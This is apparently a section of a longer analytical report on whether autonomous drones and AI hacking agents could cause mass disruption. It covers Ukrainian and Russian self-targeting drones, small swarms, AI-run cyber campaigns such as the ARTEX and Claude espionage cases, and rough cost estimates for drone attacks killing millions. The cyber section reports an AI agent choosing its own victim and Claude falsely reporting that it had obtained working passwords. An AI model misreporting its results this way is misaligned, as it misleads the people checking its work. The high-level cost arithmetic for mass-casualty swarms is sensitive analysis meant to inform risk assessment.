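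The evidence on Ukraine's Hornet drone is harder to interpret. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them to Russian military targets as they find them. Recent attacks had hit supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea, the same task at which self-targeting drones did best in the example.

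But *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, cites a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says the Hornet is linked to its operator by satellite and keeps going towards its target if the connection drops, which would be terminal guidance. Both accounts may be correct, because one drone can work either way. Until someone separates the results of the two modes, the damage that Hornets have done is weak evidence of how much autonomy adds.

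Russia has its own self-targeting drone, the V2U. Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted by the Kharkiv news outlet Gwara Media, says Russian troops used V2Us against filling stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He says such a drone can fly in a given direction and attack the first building that looks like its target type, without coordinates or satellite signals. McAuliffe describes a strike on a filling station that July in which software picked the exact point to hit.

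The filling stations in the example don't move, but preset drones still lose accuracy when jamming blocks satellite signals. Autonomy isn't the only remedy. Some Ukrainian drones compare what their cameras see with stored satellite maps, which can lead them to a particular building that people chose before launch. To hit a fixed target, a drone only needs to recognise the place, not choose it.

The word "autonomous" does not reliably describe how an attack was carried out. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use it for any vehicle without a crew. The *Jamaica Gleaner* describes a July 2025 assault by drones and ground robots as "fully autonomous", but the detail it gives is that no Ukrainian soldiers took part directly. In a similar assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered all the machines remotely, according to CSIS.

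### Swarms of three

News reports often call any large group of attacking drones a swarm. Russia's mass attacks were not swarms, according to an article from CEPA, a research institute in Washington, because the drones did not coordinate with one another. The true swarms used in Ukraine are small.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes software from the company Swarmer, which one Ukrainian unit had used more than 100 times. A typical swarm has one scout drone and two that carry bombs. The operator sets an area to search, looks at the targets marked in the scout's video and orders the strikes. The drones then decide between themselves which one will attack and when, and continue until they detect that the target is destroyed. People choose what the swarm attacks, so it is autonomous only in how it carries out the attack.

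The crew also has three members, an operator, a planner and a navigator, so there is one person for every drone. A swarm of this size saves few people, if any, compared with giving each drone its own pilot. A larger swarm would save more if the same crew could manage it. Swarmer had tested 25 drones together and was preparing to test 100. With three people managing 25, there would be about eight drones per person.

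The operator would then become the bottleneck. If it takes one minute to check a target and order a strike, 25 targets take 25 minutes, by which time a convoy may have scattered. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, and that human involvement would then slow decisions. This gives armies a strong reason to let larger swarms choose their own targets.

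Coordinating many drones in friendly airspace is not especially hard. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2024, notes that a team at a US Navy graduate school had built a swarm of 50 from ordinary commercial parts nearly a decade earlier. He expects simple swarms to spread widely but thinks few countries will manage large, advanced ones, which require far more skill, money and maintenance. A typical combat mission still uses only three drones, which supports his view. Drones in combat also face jamming and enemy fire, and Swarmer's cannot take evasive action when shot at.

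### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from the front. The operation, called Spiderweb, took about a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine had smuggled small drones close to the bases in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. Ukraine counted 41 aircraft hit, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed.

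People carried out most of the attack, although it is sometimes presented as a victory for AI. They chose the bases and aircraft to hit, and pilots steered the drones remotely. Software took over only when some drones lost their signal. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine says the software kept those drones on their planned routes and detonated their warheads automatically when the drones detected their targets.

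The route was automated, but the last step is harder to classify. If the software only recognised an aircraft that people had assigned to it, this was a form of terminal guidance. If it attacked whichever suitable aircraft it saw first, it chose its own target. Ukraine has not published enough detail to show which happened, or said how many drones relied on the software for the last step.

Autonomy was not essential in either case. Pilots flew the drones while the links worked, and drones sent to preset coordinates could have hit many parked aircraft, though not those that crews had moved since the planners last checked. Lorries, not software, got the small drones to Siberia. Self-targeting drones might have let Ukraine do without as many as 117 pilots, but they would not have shortened the smuggling operation, which most groups would probably find the hardest part to copy.

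Spiderweb also shows that an attacker can hit distant sites at the same time without a swarm. People had set the timing in advance, so the drones at one base did not need to adjust to those at another.

### What autonomy costs the attacker

Software can be better or worse than a pilot at recognising that a "tank" is made of plywood, or that a lorry belongs to the attacker's own side. CSIS reports that software can identify some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but only while its training is up to date. When defenders change their disguises, developers have to retrain it on new footage. Ukraine gets this footage from daily combat, and Brown says that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of it. An attacker who isn't fighting a war has no such supply of footage of military targets, although pictures of ordinary lorries are easy to find.

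Errors also become more dangerous the longer a drone flies on its own. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that if something goes wrong while a drone is flying 200 km without supervision, it may threaten civilians or friendly forces. He expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, at least to bring the drone to the right area. A drone that uses terminal guidance only for the last 500 metres has far less time and space in which to find the wrong target.

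An attacker who gives up the link to the drones can't call them back if a ceasefire begins or a bus drives into the search area. Nobody sees what the drones hit either, which is why Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test includes piloted drones that went to look afterwards. Small Wars Journal adds that such attacks may leave few records, such as video or operator logs. This makes it harder for a commander to learn from mistakes. It also makes it harder for investigators to establish who was responsible, which some attackers would welcome.

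Testing can reduce the errors, but it takes more work than manufacturers' demonstrations suggest. In a test that Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026, drones from seven companies had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle and hit it without a pilot's help. Six of the seven passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. That standard is low, because a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would have a 50% chance of passing.

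To be 95% confident that a system works at least nine times out of ten, a tester would need 29 successes in a row. Those successes would prove little about other conditions, such as snow, smoke or a new kind of decoy, and would show only that the drone can follow a target it has already found. A self-targeting drone also needs tests of what it ignores, because a road has far more non-targets than targets.

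An army that has to protect its own troops and answer to allies will take this seriously. A group that only wants to stop traffic might not care which lorries burn, and could skip much of the testing. But without those tests, it would have little idea before the attack whether its drones would find any lorries.

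## What do AI agents add to cyberattacks?

AI agents can break into more organisations than a skilled team could, even if most of their attempts fail. An agent that fails to get into one company's network can try the next using only some more computing time, whereas an attack drone that fails to find its target is usually lost. In the autumn of 2026, American and British agencies warned of a wave of attacks using AI agents. The attackers mostly stole data, though, and nobody has publicly linked an AI-run attack to disruption on the scale of the 2017 NotPetya worm.

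### Why a low success rate can pay

Hackers used to choose mainly between spending weeks or months on one valuable victim and running a program that tried the same attack on thousands of computers and moved on wherever it failed. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers had to choose because skilled people were scarce, and that AI agents remove the need to choose.

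An agent can change its plan when something unexpected happens, while a preset program can only handle problems its author foresaw. One person can also start hundreds of agents at once.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professional testers and several AI agents found weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent outperformed nine of the ten professionals, although it raised more false alarms than they did. One version of it cost 18 dollars an hour to run, compared with 60 dollars an hour for a professional.

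Suppose an attacker has 72,000 dollars to spend at those rates. A skilled person who needs 40 hours per target costs 2,400 dollars an attempt and, we assume, succeeds one time in five. An agent that runs for ten hours costs 180 dollars an attempt. We can estimate its success rate from a real campaign. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about 4.5%.

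The expected number of successes is the number of attempts that the budget buys, multiplied by the chance that each one works.

| | Skilled person | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 2,400 dollars | 180 dollars |
| Attempts for 72,000 dollars | 30 | 400 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 20% | 4.5% |
| Expected successes | 6 | 18 |
| Gain per success needed to break even | 12,000 dollars | 4,000 dollars |

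The agents get into three times as many organisations as the person, although each attempt is less than a quarter as likely to work. They would match the person's six successes even if just 1.5% of their attempts worked. The person needs 30 working weeks, while 100 agents running together need 40 hours.

The last row matters most for small organisations. If a criminal could extract 6,000 dollars from a firm, the attack would be worth ten hours of an agent's time but not a week of a skilled hacker's. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to expose to attack a "long tail" of obscure and poorly maintained systems that attackers used to ignore.

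The cost may fall further if the attacker doesn't pay for the AI. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon detected in October 2026, in which attackers stole access to AI models and used it to look for more access to steal. Such a group is limited by how much access it can steal before the owners notice.

The 4.5% success rate is very uncertain. The Vanguard USA also reports, citing CrowdStrike, that the same espionage group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two figures may count different things, such as organisations and individual systems. If all 140 were separate organisations among the 200, the success rate was about 70%.

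The calculation also covers only the break-in. A ransomware gang still has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, which limits how many victims it can handle at a time. A group that wants disruption for its own sake doesn't have to do either, so cheaper break-ins would help it more.

Agents help most when the attacker doesn't need to hit a particular victim. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 400 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of at least one success. But 400 attempts on a single power company aren't independent, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. The company's staff would also probably notice long before the last attempt. The economic argument therefore gives good reason to expect more attacks, but less reason to expect successful attacks on the best-defended targets.

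### From one campaign to many

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that the attackers had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work and intervened at four to six points per target. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

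According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, people chose the targets and started the campaign with very little help from AI. In the main phases after that, they did at most 20 minutes of work while Claude worked for several hours.

That December, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* concluded that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review that about 100 experts wrote for governments, reported no known case of AI running a real attack from start to finish.

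That changed within six months. On 30 July, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker gave an AI agent one instruction and left it to work. The agent compared possible targets and picked one itself, according to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, by RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin. The researchers could see this because the agent had accidentally made its own files public.

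The same month, a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, a free program that directs a team of AI agents in searching for weaknesses. He said he had meant it for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, reports that attackers were using it by August. It says some intrusions went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours, and that small groups could run several campaigns at once on a scale they couldn't manage before. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies remained available. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states were using it.

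On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about AI-driven attacks on government, police and critical infrastructure organisations around the world. It said the attacks had been under way since at least October and covered everything from the first scan of a target to the theft of data (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published similar findings on 24 November in a web post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the earlier daily rate, or more, given that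 it received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of the rise is due to AI. Investigators suspect that AI played a part in many of the Japanese breaches, but nobody has published a count, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead to dozens of reports. The FBI's December notice doesn't give a count of incidents either. AI agents generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, so defenders may detect a larger share of their attacks than of a careful human hacker's. Even so, three countries saw a change within about two months of the release of a free tool that makes such attacks easier, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

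The individual campaigns give a better idea of scale.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A few | Stolen data |
| Chinese espionage group, 2026 | More than 200 | At least 9 | Access to networks |
| Customers of a backup supplier, 2026 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | Access to accounts |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | 3 | No count | Stolen data on about 67,000 people |
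| South Korean gang, 2026 | More than 90 | No count | About 8.2 million stolen records |

The backup supplier's case shows how easily attempted break-ins can be reported as successful ones. The FBI writes that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these as attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica also reports that the attackers attempted access. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 systems that the attackers got into, about 7% of the total.

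### Who was still making the decisions?

People were still involved in these attacks in the autumn. Someone has to set ARTEX's objective, though it needs little human input after that, according to the FBI. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the December warning, adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

The FBI calls these attacks "largely automated", but the agents also choose their next action according to what they find, without a person approving each one. Their actions are therefore autonomous even when a person chose the victim. No person chose the victims of the 2017 worms, but the worms followed fixed instructions. The agent that Palo Alto Networks described in July chose both its target and its actions, which makes it a much clearer example of an autonomous cyber weapon than either worm. It is only one case, and there is little sign that most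 attackers want to give up the choice of target, since a spy usually wants particular secrets and a criminal wants a victim who can pay.

The replacement test gives different results for different campaigns. If a skilled person needs 40 hours per organisation, attacking 200 of them takes 8,000 hours. To finish in the 11 days that The Vanguard USA mentions, the espionage group would have needed about 90 people working eight hours a day. A large state could find that many, so the attack didn't strictly require autonomy. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over the attacks on more than 90 organisations. Seven people would have needed about 13 working weeks to carry out those attacks by hand, provided all seven were skilled hackers.

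Agents may have added less to the attack on the backup supplier's customers. Once attackers have broken into a shared supplier, a preset program can try the same sign-in 2,250 times. The program would probably have failed more often than agents where customers' systems differed, but it could have tried every customer on the list.

The clearest contribution of AI agents so far is to let a few people, some without much skill, do the work of dozens. Self-targeting drones have a similar advantage over piloted ones against moving lorries, but an attacker using AI agents doesn't need to buy a drone for each target.

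### Stolen data and stopped services

More computer break-ins don't necessarily cause more disruption. An intruder who copies a hospital's records does harm, but the hospital can keep treating patients. If the intruder locks the records, the hospital may have to cancel appointments. Physical damage is more disruptive still, because a wrecked generator can take months to replace, even after engineers have removed the malware from every computer.

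Most known AI-run attacks have involved only theft. The South Korean bank customers lost control of their personal data but could still use their accounts, as far as public reports show, so the theft did not amount to mass disruption.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the incidents known to the NCSC caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold they could use later. The NCSC has not said how long the downtime lasted or how many people it affected.

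Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database that police use to check warrants, and the Agriculture Department. Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX. China denies this, and the full extent of the breaches is unclear.

Several federal agencies and Microsoft also suffered large outages that autumn. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations, but gave no figures for lost services.

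By early December 2026, no AI-run attack was publicly known to have had effects comparable to those of the largest earlier attacks, such as the one on Change Healthcare or the one that caused the first Ukrainian blackout. The autumn campaigns didn't come close to any of the thresholds for a global catastrophe.

This could change quickly. The campaigns are only a few months old, and early estimates of damage can be too low. The first estimates of NotPetya's cost were less than a tenth of the later one. Spies try to stay unnoticed, so intruders who have caused no disruption may still be able to cause it. Most cyberattacks start with a break-in, whatever their purpose, so a gang with access to 162 companies can lock their files as well as copy them.

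In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. If that is right, disruptive attacks should increase roughly in line with the total number of cyberattacks. Three times as many ransomware attacks on hospitals would be a serious problem, even if none were larger than past attacks.

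Many moderate attacks would still add up to a global catastrophe only slowly. It would take about 4,000 attacks as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover to cause 10 trillion dollars in losses, Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. Few companies are large enough for an attack on them to cost as much as the one on Jaguar Land Rover.

### Why industrial control systems remain harder

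Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and factories. Reported attacks on "critical infrastructure" often don't involve these systems. An intruder who gets into an electricity company's email, payroll or customer accounts isn't necessarily any closer to switching off the power.

*SoK*, an August 2026 review of AI and critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, describes how operators have traditionally kept this infrastructure safe. They separate the networks that run machinery from other networks, use equipment that behaves predictably, follow procedures that seldom change, and leave people time to make decisions. An agent that has taken over an office computer must still find a way into the separate network, and at a well-run site there may be no way in.

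The agent then has to work out what the machinery does. AI models have learned from millions of websites, which resemble one another. But each power station combines machines in its own way, some of them decades old, and its own engineers may be the only people who fully understand it. Hackers needed 19 months to prepare even the first Ukrainian blackout.

Trial and error, which agents are good at, is also less useful against physical equipment. A failed request to a website does the attacker little harm and may reveal how to improve the next one. But a wrong command to a turbine may trigger a safety device or alert an operator, who can take over by hand, as engineers did in Ukraine in 2015, and the attacker may never get a second attempt. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, an agent with a 4.5% chance of success is a poor investment if it gets only one attempt.

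Some of the same features make the equipment harder to defend. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure has to run continuously, with old components and little time for testing. A water company can't casually turn off its pumps to install an update, the way an office can restart its computers overnight. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the NCSC's finding that many old systems, particularly in the energy industry, were never meant to be on the internet. Connecting one to the office network for convenience weakens or removes the separation that protected it.

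Operators may also create new openings for attackers by using AI themselves. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an electricity company whose staff rely on an AI assistant to diagnose faults. Attackers tamper with the information the assistant draws on, so it recommends an unsafe change that looks routine, and a tired engineer approves it. The attack wouldn't need autonomy, because a person authorises the last step.

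Attackers can sometimes stop physical services without breaching industrial control systems, as the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's business computers showed. AI agents are already good at breaking into business computers. The first mass disruption carried out by AI is therefore more likely to resemble the Colonial attack than to involve an agent taking control of a power station.

The obstacles may also shrink. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that in November 2026 the agency's head predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. A few weeks later the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Better models could shorten the months that attackers spend studying a site, but attackers would still have to cross into its control network and risk discovery at the first mistake.

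States are the most likely to attempt mass disruption through cyberattacks. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. It linked about 75% of them to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a lecture by the agency's head. A state with a large hacking service already has skilled staff and can wait years for results, so AI agents would help it mainly by letting it prepare attacks on many sites at once.

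### What AI does for defenders

*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that the ability to find flaws is as useful to people who repair software as to those who attack it. In a contest that ended in August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in widely used software and had seven teams' AI systems find and repair them. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The best AI models have improved a great deal since then.

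A software fix protects only the organisations that install it. Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows two months before WannaCry struck. AI can cut the time needed to find and write a fix from weeks to hours, but a hospital may still need weeks to test it on its own equipment. During that time, attackers can use AI to work out from the fix which flaw it corrects.

Simple openings were a bigger problem than software flaws in the autumn of 2026. The NCSC found that attackers were using nothing new and mostly exploited weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. In 2025, the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security updates. It was right about the increase, but many attackers didn't need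 an outdated system.

This is why the agency could write that good practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. The claim is plausible but less reassuring than it sounds, because organisations have had the same advice for decades and many still don't follow it. Suppose 95% of 10,000 organisations follow it fully. The other 500 used to have a fair chance that no competent attacker would ever look at them, but agents can check all 10,000 in a few days.

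Defenders can also make each attempt more expensive. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and leaving false passwords where only an intruder would look. The false passwords waste an agent's time and reveal its presence. In the earlier example, doubling the cost per attempt and halving the success rate would reduce the agents' expected successes from 18 to 4.5, fewer than the skilled person's six. Defenders can make most attacks unprofitable without stopping every one, though this won't deter an attacker who isn't after money.

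Using AI agents to fight AI agents is harder. In September the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warned that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that mistakes are much more harmful for defenders. If an attacker's agent misjudges a network, it wastes a few dollars, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers causes the disruption it was meant to prevent. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that a security company can cause such disruption by mistake.

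According to Constantin, the FBI recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers when they detect an intrusion, and that staff review the decision afterwards. This compromise relies mostly on automation, which suits attacks that gain high-level access within three hours, possibly in the middle of the night. Operators of industrial equipment can't apply it as freely, because isolating the wrong computer might stop a plant.

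David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders' main advantage is that today's agents are noisy, but the agency warns that this may not last if developers design future tools to be stealthy.

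## Could drone swarms kill on the scale of a global catastrophe?

Cyberattacks have killed few people so far, even when they disrupted hospitals. Armed drones kill directly, and some researchers argue that drones that find their own targets could kill a million people or more. A large state could probably afford enough drones, but getting them within reach of a million people is much harder. The states best able to do it also have other ways to kill that many people.

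### The argument that swarms have no upper limit

The idea reached a wide audience in November 2017 through *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In the film, unknown attackers kill politicians and students with tiny drones that can recognise particular people.

Russell (2022) worried more about autonomous weapons being used for deliberate killing on a large scale than about them hitting civilians by mistake, and he came to think campaigners had been wrong to warn mostly about mistakes. If nobody has to supervise each weapon, one person can launch as many as they can get. He adds that a war fought this way could grow from ten casualties to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable.

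Small size matters to the argument as much as autonomy does. Russell told Breaking Defense that he worries less about robotic tanks, because a modern American tank costs about $9 million and there are cheaper ways to flatten a city. Removing the crew wouldn't make tanks cheap enough to stockpile by the thousand in secret.

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) argues that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they choose both their movements and their targets. He reasons that such swarms can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that an attacker can keep adding drones until the harm passes any given threshold. He expects very large swarms to need this autonomy, because nobody could find an operator for each of a hundred thousand attack drones.

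The point about thresholds is true, but almost any weapon could pass any threshold if someone made and used enough of it. The risk therefore depends on what stops people from doing so. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn gives thresholds of one or two thousand casualties as examples. He supports the claim with displays by the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. People plan the flight paths for such displays in advance, so the displays are evidence of automation rather than autonomy. They also used far fewer than a million drones.

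Maas and colleagues quote Kallenborn's more specific claim that swarms could cause as much death and destruction as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those bombs killed at least 214,000 people, about a fifth of the one million deaths in the paper's definition of a global catastrophe.

The newest version of the argument is that drones can be less capable if they are meant to attack civilians rather than fight a battle. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, observes that armies still rely on pilots largely because battlefields are confusing. A military drone has to ignore its own side's soldiers, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs drones with none of these abilities. Choussat concludes that ethics and the military's other priorities now limit such weapons more than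 engineering does, and that cheap swarms of thousands or millions will eventually be widely available, whether in five years or fifteen.

This is a good reason not to be reassured by the slow progress of autonomy in Ukraine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that true swarm warfare, with large numbers of drones cooperating, will probably develop over several decades. That forecast is also somewhat less reassuring than it sounds. Cooperation matters a great deal against defended military targets, but drones that didn't coordinate would still be very dangerous to unprotected people, even if they wasted some attacks on the same victims.

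### What would it cost?

The best-known estimate comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he supposes that mass production lowers the price of a small armed drone to $100. If half of the drones succeed, each success takes two drones and costs $200. He doubles this to $400 to cover delivery. Hitting 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

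In general, the cost of an attack equals the number of people hit, times twice the price of a drone, divided by the share of drones that succeed. On Aguirre's figures, hitting one million people would cost $400 million, and hitting ten million $4 billion. The table shows how the cost changes under different assumptions.

| Price of a drone | Share that succeed | Drones needed to hit 1 million people | Cost for 1 million | Cost for 10 million |
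|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 50% | 2 million | 40 million dollars | 400 million dollars |
| 100 dollars | 50% | 2 million | 400 million dollars | 4 billion dollars |
| 500 dollars | 50% | 2 million | 2 billion dollars | 20 billion dollars |
| 500 dollars | 25% | 4 million | 4 billion dollars | 40 billion dollars |
| 100 dollars | 5% | 20 million | 4 billion dollars | 40 billion dollars |
| 500 dollars | 5% | 20 million | 20 billion dollars | 200 billion dollars |

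Small attack drones now cost closer to 500 dollars each, and Choussat reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. Even so, dozens of countries spend more than 4 billion dollars a year on their armed forces. A lower success rate is worse for the attacker than a higher price, because it also means building, storing and moving more drones.

Aguirre describes the 100,000 victims as fatalities, while Maas and colleagues describe them as casualties, which normally include the wounded. If half the people hit survived, killing the same number would take twice as many drones and cost twice as much. Both thresholds for a global catastrophe count deaths, so the table's figures are minimums.

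His 50% is also a guess. Russell told Crowder (2017) that a drone of this kind would need to be only 90% reliable, or even 50%. But reliability isn't the same as success, because a drone that works perfectly still kills no one if everyone nearby has gone indoors.

The war in Ukraine allows a rough check. Western estimates put Russian casualties in 2025 at about 400,000, and Choussat says that drones cause 80% of casualties in the war, which would be 320,000. If Ukraine used three million drones that year, it used nine or ten for each of those casualties. About a quarter of Russian casualties have been deaths, so that is nearly 40 drones per death. At that rate, killing a million people would take about 40 million drones. At 500 dollars a drone, doubled to cover delivery as Aguirre does, they would cost about 40 billion dollars.

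The three million figure is an assumption, and the war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide to an attack on civilians. Many Ukrainian drones were scouting or attacking vehicles, and Russian soldiers had trenches, nets and jammers, so a surprise attack on civilians would probably need fewer drones per victim. But skilled pilots who could see their targets steered most of the Ukrainian drones, and an attack without such pilots might need more. Killing a million people could therefore plausibly take anywhere from Aguirre's 2 million drones to 40 million, a range too wide to support much confidence either way.

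### Chicken wire and the Blitz

Scharre replied to the film within weeks in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article shared by CNAS, the research institute where he works. He called the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes him at length, he disputed four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody can defend against them, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can coordinate very large attacks. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

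He also conceded that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology is already everywhere. He doesn't deny that such weapons could kill people, but he disagrees with Russell about how many they could kill.

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues answered in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes much of their answer, including their reply on defences. They cite the Blitz, Germany's bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few countries have ever had a stronger reason to improve their defences, they argue, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, lower than at the start.

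An attacker can get past nearly all the active defences and still kill far fewer people than the number of weapons suggests, as happened in the Blitz. The bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians, or roughly one per sortie, although a bomber could carry a tonne or more of explosives. Guns and fighters stopped very few bombers, but people went into shelters, left the cities or were elsewhere when the bombs fell.

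The comparison with bombing isn't exact, because small drones can follow people into places that bombs rarely reached. Choussat argues that nets and other defences work locally but can't cover a whole city. People also can't stay indoors indefinitely, because they need food and medical care. Kallenborn is less pessimistic, citing a count of 537 systems already on sale for stopping aerial drones, far more than are sold for stopping a nuclear bomb, but he accepts that their effectiveness is uncertain. In one model he describes, eight drones attacking together overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences, though electronic jamming would have reduced the number of hits.

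Real attacks don't settle whether drone swarms could kill on the scale of a global catastrophe. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent a group of homemade drones against Russian bases. Russia said it had stopped them all, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million. Kallenborn found no independent evidence for that claim, and sources disagree on whether there were 10, 13 or 31 drones.

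Scharre's doubt about governments has held up so far. Nine years later, governments buy cheap attack drones in enormous numbers but use them mostly against soldiers and equipment. No government is publicly known to have stockpiled tiny drones for killing civilians.

### Drones for less than a dollar

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin drew on the usual objections to the film *Slaughterbots* to list the conditions for a catastrophe. Basic drones would have to cost less than 10 dollars, and perhaps less than one. They would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, or larger drones to carry them, and defences would have to lag behind. There would also have to be an arms race, a major war, a large cyberattack or a mistaken command. AI more capable than people would have to arrive late, because otherwise it would be the greater danger.

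Turchin's one-dollar figure comes from his estimate of what it would cost to kill everyone on Earth, though Maas and colleagues mention it when discussing how cheap drones would need to be for a global catastrophe. He assumed 10 billion people and a price of 30 dollars per drone, the cheapest he could find with a camera. The total was 300 billion dollars, even if every drone killed someone. He thought a superpower might spend at most 100 billion, so each drone would have to cost 10 dollars, or less if many failed.

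By the same calculation, at 30 dollars a drone, the drones needed to kill one million people would cost 30 million dollars. The price condition therefore matters for human extinction but hardly at all for the one-million threshold. The range condition also matters less, since attackers would not have to reach remote islands.

He thinks drones alone are unlikely to cause extinction and suggests a chance of about 1%, but doesn't show how he reached that figure. He thinks they are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. It might then be impossible to tell how many of the deaths the drones caused.

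Estimates of drone numbers can be badly wrong. Turchin cited a projection that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, but Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at around 5 million.

### Can factories make enough?

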